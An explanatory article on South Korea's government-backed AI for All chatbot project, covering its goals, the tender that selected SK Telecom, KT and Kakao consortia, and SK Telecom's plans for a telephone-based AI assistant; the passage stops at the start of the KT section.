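# The three consortia running South Korea's AI for All service

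## What AI for All is

AI for All (모두의 AI, also translated by some outlets as "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government project to give every resident a free AI chatbot, and in time software that carries out tasks for them, running mainly on Korean AI models. The Ministry of Science and ICT, under Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, runs the project, but private companies build and operate the services. Three consortia, groups of companies and institutions that bid together under one lead company, are each preparing a service. The lead companies are SK Telecom and KT, the country's two largest telecom operators, and Kakao, the internet company behind KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. As of 6 December 2026, none of the services has opened to the general public, and they are scheduled to launch on 15 December. Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services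 on 15 December* described the consortia as completing their final reviews.

### What the project promises

The ministry announced the project on 13 July 2026. According to the government's own account, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), anyone in the country would be able to use a general-purpose chatbot free and without usage limits. In the same announcement, the ministry promised that an AI agent would be available by the end of the year to help people search and apply for public services.

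The chatbot is meant to answer questions on any subject, as ChatGPT does. Public agents are meant to handle government services. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) lists the ministry's examples: issuing a resident registration transcript inside the chat window, reserving public facilities, recommending scholarships, and finding and applying for welfare benefits. Specialised agents each cover one field, such as health, tax or property. All three consortia have to offer the whole range, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026).

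In AI for All, "built on Korean models" means that qualifying Korean models must account for at least 50 percent of a service's model usage, and models from other Korean companies for at least another 30 percent (Han, 2026, *Can AI be a public utility?*). Foreign models can therefore account for at most 20 percent.

Much of this will probably come after the service launches in December. Edaily's *‘모두의 AI’에 공공 AX 성과물 연계…외부 개방 추진·독파모 평가 손질* (26 November 2026) describes a service centred on the chatbot this year, followed in 2027 by agents that book high-speed rail tickets or point people to welfare benefits. This looks like a retreat from the July announcement, though perhaps a partial one, since Telecompaper still lists agent functions among the project's aims.

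AI for All will be three separate services under a joint brand, 모두의 AI, rather than a single app. At a briefing in September, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said that people would probably have to sign up for each service separately because the three run on different platforms, according to 안 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"*, an iNews24 report. The ministry confirmed the joint brand on 2 December, as 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, 대국민 AI 브랜드 확정…15일 동시 출시*. Each operator will rely on channels it already has: SK Telecom on telephone calls and text messages, Kakao on its messaging app, and KT on property and shopping information and television, according to 김 (2026) in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*.

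### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose someone types a request into one of these services: find me a room by the sea for Saturday, and book it.

A foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data, interprets the sentence and writes the reply. The same model can also handle a tax question, so companies can build many different services on one model. The model takes in the request as tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A request like this one might come to about two dozen tokens and the reply to several hundred. Companies count usage and cost in tokens. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* describes the service as having "no token limits", which means that it will not cut people off after a quota, although somebody still pays for every token.

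An AI agent can book a room for the user, while an ordinary chatbot would only list some. According to *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥* (안, 2026), KT's consortium gave reporters nearly the same example on 7 October. Its service finds lodging that fits the user's tastes and dates, takes the user through to a reservation, enters it in a calendar and sends a reminder when the trip is near. Each step sends more text through the model, so an agent tends to use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

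To make the reservation, the agent needs access to the guesthouse's booking system. An API is an interface that provides this access by letting one computer system request data or actions from another. Many small businesses have no API. For these, SK Telecom's consortium plans to have its system look up the contact details and connect the user to a call-assistance service, according to Financial News' *"AI for All" to Be Built by SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT* (2026). The same problem arises with public offices, which is why so much of the project depends on connections between computer systems as well as on the quality of the models.

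### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Bae presents the plan; the ministry opens bidding |
| 28 August | The ministry selects three consortia from six applicants |
| 4 September | Kick-off meeting in Seoul |
| October | Closed beta tests, open only to a limited group of users |
| 15 December | Planned public launch |

The beta tests slipped by a few weeks, but the launch was still planned for the end of the year. In July the ministry had planned the tests for late September. By the kick-off meeting, KT was talking about late September or early October, SK Telecom about October and Kakao about mid-October. Kim Kyung-man said the early tests would focus on safety.

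### Why the government wants it

Officials give two main reasons, unequal access to AI and dependence on foreign companies.

Bae said in a speech on 13 July that people should learn AI as they learn Hangul (the Korean alphabet) and arithmetic, and should be able to use it without worrying about the cost (quoted in 정, 2026, *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*). Han reports that officials have also warned that gaps in access to AI could grow into wider economic and social divides.

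The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) reports from the bidding documents that two-thirds of Koreans have tried AI and 44.5 percent, about 23 million people, use generative AI regularly, but only 1.8 million pay for it. Kim and Han give similar figures and describe the roughly 21 million people on free plans as the project's main audience. TechSpot, however, cites a government survey in which about a quarter of South Koreans, or nearly 13 million people, pay for AI services. The two figures can hardly be measuring the same thing, and TechSpot does not give the survey's name or wording. The government bases its case on the lower figure. If the higher one were right, far fewer people would be limited to free plans.

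Even on the lower figure, most of the people the project is aimed at already have a free chatbot. AI for All would give them uncapped use and, if the operators can manage it, better quality. Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (1 December 2026) describes the government's aim as free access to performance close to that of paid foreign services. The operators have been more cautious. Kim Se-woong, a vice president at Kakao, said in September that Korean services might find it hard for now to beat the American companies' tools on performance alone, and that Kakao would compete on convenience.

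At the kick-off meeting, Bae told the consortia that the project would fail unless it offered something clearly different from foreign AI, and that people could be badly disappointed if their first try felt like the telecom and platform companies' existing products (안, *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*, 2026). His main answer is public agents, which he called the first priority in July because they would offer functions that foreign platforms lack (The Express Tribune, *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*, 2026). But many agents appear to have been postponed to 2027, so the December service will have to attract people largely without them.

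The argument about dependence on foreign AI starts from market share. The bidding documents put ChatGPT at 23.45 million Korean users in April 2026, Google's Gemini at 8.45 million and Anthropic's Claude at 2.41 million. A foreign company could raise its fees, tighten its limits or withdraw its service, and Koh cites this risk as a reason for the project. SK Telecom's chief executive went further in a speech on 4 September, which 안 and 정 (2026) report in *한자리 모인 SKT·카카오·KT 대표…'모두의 AI' 전략 공개*. He argued that AI has become a strategic asset for states, so daily life in Korea could come to a halt if people lost access to foreign models. He also conceded that Korean models still lag behind foreign ones. He has an obvious interest in the argument because his company sells a domestic alternative, but the market share figures come from the bidding documents, not from him.

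The project also has an industrial motive, which officials acknowledge openly. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential policy chief, wrote in July that free domestic services would let "demand and data" accumulate on Korean platforms and help the domestic market grow. Pranab Baruah, a policy analyst whom Han quotes, calls the project "essentially an industrial policy" and points to the quotas for Korean models. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, compares it to earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. Haggard writes for KEI, an institute that distributes its material on behalf of a Korean research body. He is broadly enthusiastic, but he cautions that although a government can decide to provide access, whether people gain from AI depends on how it affects their work and the decisions others make about them.

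### The plan to withdraw

Kim Yong-beom set out the state's role in a Facebook post on 21 July (최, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*). He argued that building an AI market carries such high early risks that nobody will move first if the state leaves it to the market alone. In his view, the state should therefore bear the initial risk, open public data to companies, and bring AI agents into public services so that a new market forms around them. The market would still handle making, selling and using AI throughout, and the state would step back once the market could sustain itself. He described this as a state that organises markets rather than one that produces or controls.

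The ministry plans to supply processors this year and extend its support to running costs from 2027. It will then phase out the support as the platforms gain users and find their own revenue models, according to Kim and Han. The programme runs through 2030.

Kim's plan is in tension with the July promise. A free, unlimited service costs more to run with every user it attracts, so an operator that has to survive without state support must either earn money from something other than the chatbot or change the terms. The government had not settled the matter two weeks before launch. On 1 December, according to Edaily, it was considering vouchers and "data dividends" to attract users and encourage competition. In early July, Bae had similarly suggested that people whose AI agents contribute something of recognised value could receive credit towards their own use of AI (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로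 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*).

At the September briefing, each of the three operators gave a goal of about 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. A launch on 15 December leaves them about two weeks of full public service to reach it.

### A public utility?

The Wall Street Journal covered the project in August, around the time the ministry named the operators. Han reports that the Journal described AI for All as the first major state-led effort to treat generative AI as a public utility. According to a TechSpot article of 29 August, which links to the Journal's story, residents should eventually be able to use the services to book doctors' appointments and look for apartments, small businesses to calculate tax and check whether they qualify for government support, and parents to get recommendations for educational material. The article adds that the ministry had not disclosed the total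 cost.

AI for All resembles a utility in its reach, since the plan covers the whole population, but less so in how it is organised. Households usually pay for water and electricity according to how much they use, whereas AI for All, as first announced, is free and lets people choose among three competing suppliers. The government also says it intends to withdraw from the project.

### The national foundation model project

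AI for All depends on Korean models good enough for daily use, and several of those models come from companies in an earlier government programme, the national foundation model project. On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop large language models with purely domestic technology. The government promised them a combined 200 billion won in support, including data and processors, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

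The project is a competition in which the ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. Naver was eliminated in January 2026 because of doubts about the data independence of its model HyperCLOVA X, not its technical ability, according to Nam. By July four teams were competing: LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and Motif Technologies, which had not led any of the original five teams. The ministry intended to keep three of them in August. The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* reported that SK Telecom's model A.X K2 had passed the second stage by the time the company applied to run AI for All.

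The foundation model project pays for the development of Korean models, and AI for All is meant to give those models users, whose activity should help improve them. Companies did not need a place in the foundation model project to lead an AI for All consortium. KT and Kakao both failed to win one in 2025 but were chosen as consortium leaders a year later.

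## How the three operators were chosen

The ministry chose the operators through an open tender that lasted about six and a half weeks. It ran the tender with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public body that also works with the winners on the project. On 21 July, officials from both explained the terms to interested companies in Seoul and took questions. 안 (2026) wrote up the questions and answers in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

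### What a bid had to contain

Besides the chatbot, each bid had to include specialised agents that drew on the company's own strengths, and a public agent that would alert people in advance to services they need, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, conceded at the briefing that the schedule was tight, with tests in September and a launch in December, but argued that it was feasible because companies would build on existing models rather than develop new ones.

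The promise of free, unlimited use applied only to the essential functions of the chatbot and the public agent. Operators could still run advertising or charge for specialised and more advanced functions.

Bidders also had to meet the minimum shares for Korean models, and bids that relied more on Korean models would score higher, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*. The service had to be new. A company could connect it to an existing app, but the ministry would not accept a few AI functions added to a platform the company already ran. Bidders could choose whether to build an app or a website.

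The project aimed for a chatbot with more than 10 million users, roughly a fifth of the population, according to 박's report of 9 August. Lee Jong-geun said that users' experience of performance mattered more than benchmark scores, and that user numbers might ultimately be decisive. He also suggested that, after an annual review, the government should consider replacing any operator that has very few users. Winning the tender may therefore not guarantee a place until the programme ends in 2030.

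### Who could join

The membership rules were mostly loose. A bidder did not need a partner from the national foundation model project. A company that had dropped out of that project could still count its own model towards the Korean share if the model met the project's standard of independence. NIPA put no special limits on which public bodies or client organisations could take part. Its officials thought that including Korean AI chip makers, many of them start-ups, could improve a bid's score.

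Lee Myeon-seong, who leads NIPA's AI for All team, thought one company could join two consortia as long as their services differed. He said the agency still had to work out what would happen if both consortia won.

The rule on impaired capital was much stricter. A company's capital is impaired when its accumulated losses exceed its reserves and cut into the money its shareholders paid in. Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice president, said in October that the tender conditions had made it hard for such companies to become formal consortium members, according to *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026). It is unclear from Kim's remarks whether any impairment was enough to exclude a company or only a complete loss of capital.

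The rule presumably protects the state from partners that might fail partway through a five-year programme. But start-ups often lose money for years while they develop a product, so the rule mainly excludes them, however good their technology is. It is also in some tension with the tender's scoring, which rewarded bidders for helping the Korean AI industry. Kakao responded by setting up an alliance outside its consortium, through which excluded start-ups can still work on the service. However, they depend on an arrangement with Kakao and have no formal place in the project.

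### The six bids

Lee Jong-geun had expected about ten bids, possibly more. The ministry extended the deadline from 11 August to 5 p.m. on 18 August without moving the launch date.

Four consortia, led by SK Telecom, KT, Kakao and ESTsoft, submitted bids, and two smaller AI companies, Xenon (제논) and MKD (엠케이디), bid alone. *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the consortium members. SK Telecom presented itself as controlling every layer of the business, from models to data centres. KT emphasised the number of leading Korean AI companies in its consortium.

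ESTsoft, which sells software and AI services including search, chatbots and "AI humans", was the best organised of the three losing bidders. Nine days before the deadline, 박 found that ESTsoft was the only prospective bidder whose consortium had largely taken shape. Its partners included the cloud company Megazone, the office-software maker Polaris Office, WiseNut, SureSoftTech and the Korea Productivity Center. Together they could supply cloud services, software and security, but the group had no mobile network and no messaging app on the scale of KakaoTalk.

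Xenon based its bid on 제나, a portal for AI agents that it had been running since May. It had a working product roughly like the one the ministry wanted, but no partners to bring it users. MKD is a start-up that develops its own AI model and a platform called Keural, mainly for business customers.

### How LG came to join Kakao

LG Uplus, the third mobile carrier, had looked like a rival bidder until the last day. In July it was planning to bid with LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory (서, 2026, *이통3사·네카오, 정부 '모두의 AI' 참여 채비*). On 9 August, 박 still listed it among the companies recruiting partners for their own bids.

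The press was still describing a separate LG bid on deadline day. Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers and Kakao Join "AI for Everyone" Project Bid* said that LG Uplus would draw on the whole group through a framework called "One LG". 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*, published 21 minutes after the deadline, also counted LG Uplus as the leader of a consortium. The ministry's list of applicants, released less than three hours later, contained no LG bid. LG Uplus, LG AI Research, LG Electronics and the IT services company LG CNS were all members of Kakao's consortium. Since proposals had closed at 5 p.m., the companies must have settled the arrangement before the last reports of a separate bid appeared.

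The Asia Business Daily reported the switch without giving LG's reason. Kakao said only that the project needed AI models, contact with the public, operating experience and expertise in particular fields, and that it had looked for partners with a proven record in each.

Kakao and LG AI Research had plausible reasons to work together, though neither company has confirmed them. Kakao had the messaging app but had failed to win a place in the national foundation model project, while LG AI Research had a model that had passed the project's second stage. The quotas also required every bidder to use other companies' Korean models, so Kakao would have needed an outside supplier in any case.

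As a result, all three mobile carriers take part in AI for All. SK Telecom and KT lead consortia, and LG Uplus is a member of Kakao's. LG Uplus's membership also meant that Kakao and LG, which might have competed for the same places, submitted a joint bid.

### Why Naver stayed out

Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, was the most notable absentee. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud was still looking for partners on 9 August, according to 박. By deadline day it had decided not to bid.

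A Naver Cloud representative said the company had not bid because an internal review had led it to concentrate on projects already under way (이, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*). Those projects are mostly for industry and government, and include a cloud system for the shipbuilder HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering and a military AI project with Korea University. Konan Technology, which had also seemed likely to bid, gave a similar explanation.

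Nam reports other reasons, which Naver itself has not given. The company was reportedly worried about the short timetable and about having to use other companies' models, and it expected a limited return on the required investment. It also already offers free AI services on its own platforms. Nam thinks Naver had become cautious after it was eliminated from the national foundation model project in January, because another setback in a government programme would add to doubts about its AI.

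The worries about time and money are plausible, since the ministry admitted that the schedule was tight. The January elimination is a weaker explanation by itself, because KT and Kakao had also failed in the foundation model project, and Motif Technologies joined KT's consortium in August, the same month it lost its place in that project.

The 50 percent quota for Korean models may have mattered more to Naver. It applied the foundation model project's standard of independence, and the doubts about Naver's model HyperCLOVA X had concerned data independence. If HyperCLOVA X fell short, Naver would have had to run at least half of a national service on its competitors' models. That would make the requirement to use outside models a considerably greater burden for Naver than for Kakao or KT, though neither Nam nor 이 reports that Naver reasoned this way.

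### The written review and the presentation

The ministry first checked that the bidders were eligible. All six seem to have passed, because the first reported elimination came in the written review. *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논* (서, 안 and 최, 2026) gives the points for both stages that followed.

| Stage | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Written review | Competitiveness of the AI models and service | 40 |
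| Written review | Use of processors and plans for running the infrastructure | 30 |
| Written review | Plan for developing the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Convenience, and strategy for attracting and keeping users | 50 |
| Presentation | Quality and stability of the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem | 20 |
| Presentation | Bonus for the scale of "company matching" | up to 3 |

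"Company matching" probably means the resources that the companies themselves commit alongside the state's.

The ministry told the bidders the result of the written review on 21 August. MKD was eliminated, and the other five went through. Industry sources named the five, and Money Today's *A 'Everyone's AI' that everyone can use as easily as Hangul* (2026) also reported that five companies had passed. A ministry official said the reviewers had judged each bid suitable or unsuitable, mainly on technical grounds. If so, the written review was a pass-or-fail test, and the order of the remaining bidders depended largely or entirely on the presentations.

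The bidders gave their presentations at NIPA's offices in Seoul on 27 August, between 9 a.m. and about 5 p.m. Each had 25 minutes to present and 25 to answer the reviewers' questions, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 발표평가 종료⋯이르면 28일 최종 사업자 공개 [현장]*. Kakao and ESTsoft presented first, followed by KT, SK Telecom and Xenon. Representatives of partner companies also attended, including the chief executive of Upstage, one of KT's model suppliers.

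The bidders also showed videos of their prototypes, according to Financial News. A video can show reviewers what a company intends to build and how far it has got, but it is much weaker evidence of how the service would handle unexpected requests or millions of users at once. The questions afterwards could only partly make up for that.

### The result

The ministry announced the three winners the next morning. It had not fixed the number in advance. Lee Jong-geun had said in July that the ministry would choose two companies if it judged that only two could do the job well, and three if three seemed appropriate.

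김 argues in an analysis of the result on 28 August that the ministry gave more weight to a bidder's ability to spread the service than to the performance of its models, and that this favoured companies with large existing audiences. The points support much of this, since convenience and users counted for 50 points and quality and stability for 30. The scoring helped large companies but did not guarantee that they would win, because convenience is partly a matter of design, which a small company can do well, and the competitiveness of the models had already counted for 40 points in the written review.

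Two days before the announcement, Lee Hyeon-kyu, a professor of computer engineering at Incheon National University, warned against this kind of outcome in his column *‘모두의 AI’ 사업의 성공 조건* (2026). He argued that the point of choosing several operators is to test different approaches, and that big platforms and telecom companies would produce similar services. He wanted at least one small or medium-sized company among the winners, partly because such companies make decisions faster and the launch was only about four months away. He accepted that large operators offer stable infrastructure and early users.

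The ministry chose two telecom companies and a platform company. Smaller firms take part in all three consortia, which addresses some of Lee's concern, but none of them leads one. The evidence on his argument about speed is mixed so far, since the beta tests were delayed but the December launch has not been.

Whether the ministry chose well is hard to judge because it withheld the scores and rankings at the applicants' request, Nam reports. The companies had a commercial interest in this, since a poor mark for quality could put off users and partners before the service opened. But without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how narrowly ESTsoft and Xenon lost. If fewer than three points separated third place from fourth, the bonus for company matching could have decided who runs a national service. Outsiders also cannot check 김's explanation, because they do not know whether the winners led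 on both quality and reach or whether a large audience made up for a weaker product.

Under the plan the ministry presented in July, the top-ranked of the three winners would receive twice as many processors as each of the other two.

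## The SK Telecom consortium and its telephone service

SK Telecom is building A.Dot All (에이닷올) around the telephone. People will be able to use it by phone call, text message, app or website, and the company also wants its AI to make calls for them. The service will run mainly on SK Telecom's own model, A.X K2, alongside models from other Korean companies.

SK Telecom has about 22.5 million mobile lines, and about 10 million people a month use its existing AI assistant app, A. (pronounced "A dot"), according to The Korea Times' *SKT joins government's 'AI for All' initiative to expand public access* (2026). The company can promote A.Dot All to those people, but it cannot just relabel the old app, because the tender required a new service.

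### The members

SK Telecom runs the models and the platform, and most of the other members supply a service in one field. According to Financial News' *SK Telecom Co., Ltd. (SKT) Partners with Finance, Education, and Healthcare Companies* (2026), SK Telecom's system is meant to work out what a person needs from their request, pick a model that suits the task and bring in the partner that covers the field. Someone looking for a doctor would therefore not have to choose between clinic apps.

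The table covers 17 of the consortium's 20 members. It draws mainly on *SKT, '모두의 AI' 컨소시엄 출범…의료·돌봄·교육 등 8개 특화 서비스 개발* (박, 2026) and *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산* (서, 2026). The entry for Habit Factory comes from 서's list of bidders.

| Field | Members | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | SK Telecom | Models, platform, network and overall operation |
| Search | Liner | Specialised search |
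| Finance and payment | Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Habit Factory | Payment within a conversation (the two card companies); financial services |
| Transport | Tmap Mobility | Transport services |
| Media | SK Broadband | Content |
| Public services | Persona AI | Public data and the public agent |
| Health | Goodoc | Finding clinics with same-day appointments, booking and check-in |
| Health | Soundable Health | Health advice, with checks by medical staff |
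| Education | Elice Group | Education services |
| Small businesses | Channel Corporation, Alfred, the tax accountants' association's computing company | Automated replies to customers, tax and accounts, referral to a tax accountant |
| AI models and infrastructure | Nota, Selectstar | Technology behind the service |
| Security | AIM Intelligence | AI security |

Persona AI's agent has to explain procedures such as reporting a change of address or getting housing support, and give the basis for each answer and the date to which it applies. The date matters because an answer based on last year's rules could make someone miss out on a benefit. The agent also has to check the user's identity and then take them to the application.

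The consortium almost certainly has 20 companies and institutions, including SK Telecom. SK Telecom's press release of 19 August gives this figure, and the company should know the size of its own consortium. 박 gives the same figure after the launch ceremony in September, and Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers Join Forces for "AI for Everyone" Project... Kakao Also Steps In* counts 19 companies joining SK Telecom. But Financial News' *SK Telecom to Build an AI Assistant for Everyone, Beta Launch Set for October* (2026) counts 20 "in addition to itself", which would make 21.

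Some press reports give a figure of 31, which also counts 11 companies that signed separate business agreements with SK Telecom, as 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, explain. These companies, which include Hana Bank, NH Nonghyup Bank, T-Money Mobility and Altos Ventures, are partners rather than consortium members.

Kim (2026), in *KTCorporation Selected as “AI for Everyone” Provider… to Roll Out AI Assistants*, also gives the total of 31, but the English headline names the wrong company. The article is about SK Telecom, and the headline of the Korean version, Edaily's *SKT, ‘모두의 AI’ 사업자 선정…전 국민에 AI 비서 푼다* (2026), names SKT. The English text also says SK Telecom's consortium ranked first in "the second evaluation", which could mean the presentation stage of the tender or could be a garbled reference to A.X K2's result in the national foundation model project.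 The ministry has not published its ranking, so the phrase is weak evidence that SK Telecom won the tender outright.

### Calling and texting the AI

Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business division, described the telephone service in an interview with 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*. Users dial a set number and tell the AI what they want. The company calls this "appless" use. People who prefer the app can ask its AI to place a call for them.

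SK Telecom is combining its network with speech recognition and speech synthesis so that people can use an AI model by phone. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, the model generates a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Users who send a text message get a written answer, which requires neither speech step.

The company hopes that calls and texts will bring in older people and others with little experience of digital services, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*. This seems plausible, because most people who struggle with apps have made telephone calls all their lives, and they can call without installing anything, learning a new screen or typing on a small keyboard.

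Phone calls also have disadvantages, some of which affect older people most. A list of five clinics is harder to remember when read aloud than to look through on a screen, and a caller cannot see whether the AI has misheard a name. Poor hearing makes both problems worse. A text message summarizing each call afterward would help.

Verifying callers' identities may be a bigger difficulty. Han (2026) reports in *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* that SK Telecom wants its agent to take people through authentication, application and payment, and to offer agent functions by phone and text to those who find apps and websites difficult. People can ask general questions without proving who they are, but they usually have to prove it when they apply for a benefit. If callers need a smartphone for that step, telephone access will help older people find out about a benefit but not get it.

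Kakao and LG Uplus also plan to release a light version of a telephone AI service this year.

### SK Telecom's survey

SK Telecom surveyed 1,064 of its subscribers about AI for All and published the results in late November, less than three weeks before the planned launch. According to 홍 (2026), in *SKT ‘모두의AI’ 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"*, 84.6 percent said they would be willing to use the service. This total includes 24.3 percent who wanted to use it actively and 60.3 percent who would like to use it if they had the chance.

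The second answer commits people to very little, especially when the service is free. The 24.3 percent is probably the better estimate of early demand, though still a high one. Applied to all of SK Telecom's mobile lines, it would come to about 5.5 million people, slightly above the company's goal of 5 million monthly users by the end of the year. That figure assumes that the respondents were typical of subscribers, that each line represents a different person, and that everyone who expressed keen interest would try the service within about two weeks of launch. Customers of other companies could make up some of any shortfall.

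There is good reason to doubt that the respondents were typical. 홍 does not explain how SK Telecom chose them, and the company has an interest in showing strong demand. About 80 percent had already heard of the project, perhaps because publicity had worked or because people who follow AI were more likely to answer.

The other answers are more informative because a company gains less from them. When asked what mattered most in choosing an AI service, 31.8 percent of respondents chose accuracy and quality, and 30.6 percent chose connections to a range of services and ease of use. Among teenagers, 53 percent chose connections and ease of use. The most popular area of use was everyday life, including shopping, entertainment and getting around, at 31.1 percent, followed by public administration at 23.6 percent, then care and health at 20 percent.

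A third of respondents said they looked forward to the privacy and security expertise SK Telecom had built up as a telecom company, which is surprising because the company has suffered a major data breach. The flattering wording of that option may have encouraged people to choose it.

The survey provides little information about the people telephone access could help most. 홍 reports that respondents in their fifties had relatively high hopes for public services, but gives no separate results for anyone older. The published results also don't show how many people would rather telephone an AI than open an app.

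### Booking a restaurant by phone

김 reported that at a seminar on 14 October, Yoon Hyun-sang, who is in charge of planning for A. at SK Telecom, explained how the company wants A.Dot All to handle a request such as a table for four on Saturday at half past six, from someone who mentions that they will bring a dog.

The AI looks for suitable restaurants, and the user picks one. The AI then calls the restaurant from the user's number. When the owner answers, the AI says it is an AI agent calling on the user's behalf and asks, for example, whether the restaurant can take four people at 6:30. It can also ask whether there is parking or a separate room, and whether the user can bring a dog. After the call, it would tell the user what the owner said.

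SK Telecom has said that users will give final confirmation and approval when the AI takes actions for them. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is awkward to apply during a live phone call. If a restaurant owner has no table at half past six but offers one at eight, then unless the AI already has permission to accept, it must keep the owner waiting while it asks the user, or hang up and call back, when someone else may have taken the table.

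Yoon gave two reasons for using the telephone. A restaurant that has not joined an online booking platform still has a telephone, so the AI can try to book a table there. Also, when a booking company offers an API, the AI can use only the functions it supports. The API might accept a date and a number of guests but have no way to ask about bringing a dog, while a restaurant owner can answer almost any question over the phone.

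The restaurant therefore doesn't need to do any technical work to take the AI's call. For a national service, connecting thousands of small businesses one by one would be slow, and many would see little reason to cooperate. SK Telecom has also considered having the AI call institutions that lack an API.

The company has also developed a health care prototype with Goodoc. The user searches for a hospital that is open at night, and the AI telephones it to ask how many people are waiting, which is hard to find by searching. Yoon also described more personal calls, in which the AI tells a family member that the user will be home late or asks whether they need anything from the shop.

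### Where a call can fail

Yu Kyung-sang, the head of SK Telecom's in-house AI company, argued in a column on 24 August that AI for All should count completed tasks rather than conversations, because small errors can build up as an agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts (reported in 안 (2026), *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*). He was writing about agents in general, but the argument also applies to booking by phone, which has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

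If a booking takes seven steps, and each works 95 percent of the time independently of the others, the whole booking succeeds only about 70 percent of the time. With 99 percent reliability at each step, it succeeds about 93 percent of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a convincing demonstration of one call reveals little about how often calls will work. Kim Ji-hoon told 서 that the share of tasks the AI completes matters more than the number of monthly users, but the interview gives no completion rate for the prototype.

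Some failures would be ordinary. The restaurant may not answer on a busy evening, or the AI may mishear the owner over the kitchen noise. The owner may want a deposit, so the booking would also involve a payment. A mistake about the time could go unnoticed until the guests arrive.

The owner may also refuse to talk to an AI. The AI rightly identifies itself, since the owner would otherwise think a customer was calling, but this makes it easy for them to hang up. ZDNet Korea reported in a headline on 24 November that SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and Naver would block AI agents' calls to their customer-service centres. SK Telecom may have good security reasons for this, but it will be asking restaurants to accept a kind of call that it does not accept itself.

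Calling from the user's own number lets the restaurant ring back and reach the person who wants the table. It also ties the user to whatever the AI says. If the AI books the wrong day and nobody comes, the restaurant will have the user's number, not SK Telecom's. AI for All is supposed to serve everyone, but it is unclear how SK Telecom would place these calls for customers of KT or LG Uplus, whose numbers are on other networks.

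### What should be ready at launch

The chatbot is the most certain part of the December service. SK Telecom said in August that the chatbot would first offer conversation, search and summaries, analysis of documents and images, and help with schedules, and that the company would later develop it into an agent. By mid-September, its year-end plan consisted of the chatbot, an assistant for public services, and a few agent functions that can carry out tasks. The company also plans to let users obtain certificates through Government24, the state's online portal, and PASS, an identity-verification app.

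People should also be able to use A.Dot All by phone and text from the start. On 2 December, Kim described it as a service that people can use in both ways.

The restaurant call is much less certain. In October, SK Telecom was still developing calls on the user's behalf and the other functions that carry out tasks, and was examining possible problems with identity checks, security and payment. It was also still working on an assistant for job seekers that would read a user's CV, recommend new vacancies as they appear and suggest other kinds of work. Kim's December description covers people phoning the AI, but not the AI phoning a restaurant. The "few" agent functions due this year may include some version of the calling agent, but SK Telecom has not guaranteed it.

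Yoon explained in October why the company might release functions before they are polished. He said that global technology companies were changing so fast that SK Telecom was following them, and that it would rather launch quickly and improve the service as customers responded. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot, whose users can ignore a poor answer, but riskier for an agent that makes telephone calls, because some of its mistakes will affect restaurant owners and receptionists who did not agree to test it.

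## The KT consortium and its links to portals, shops and television

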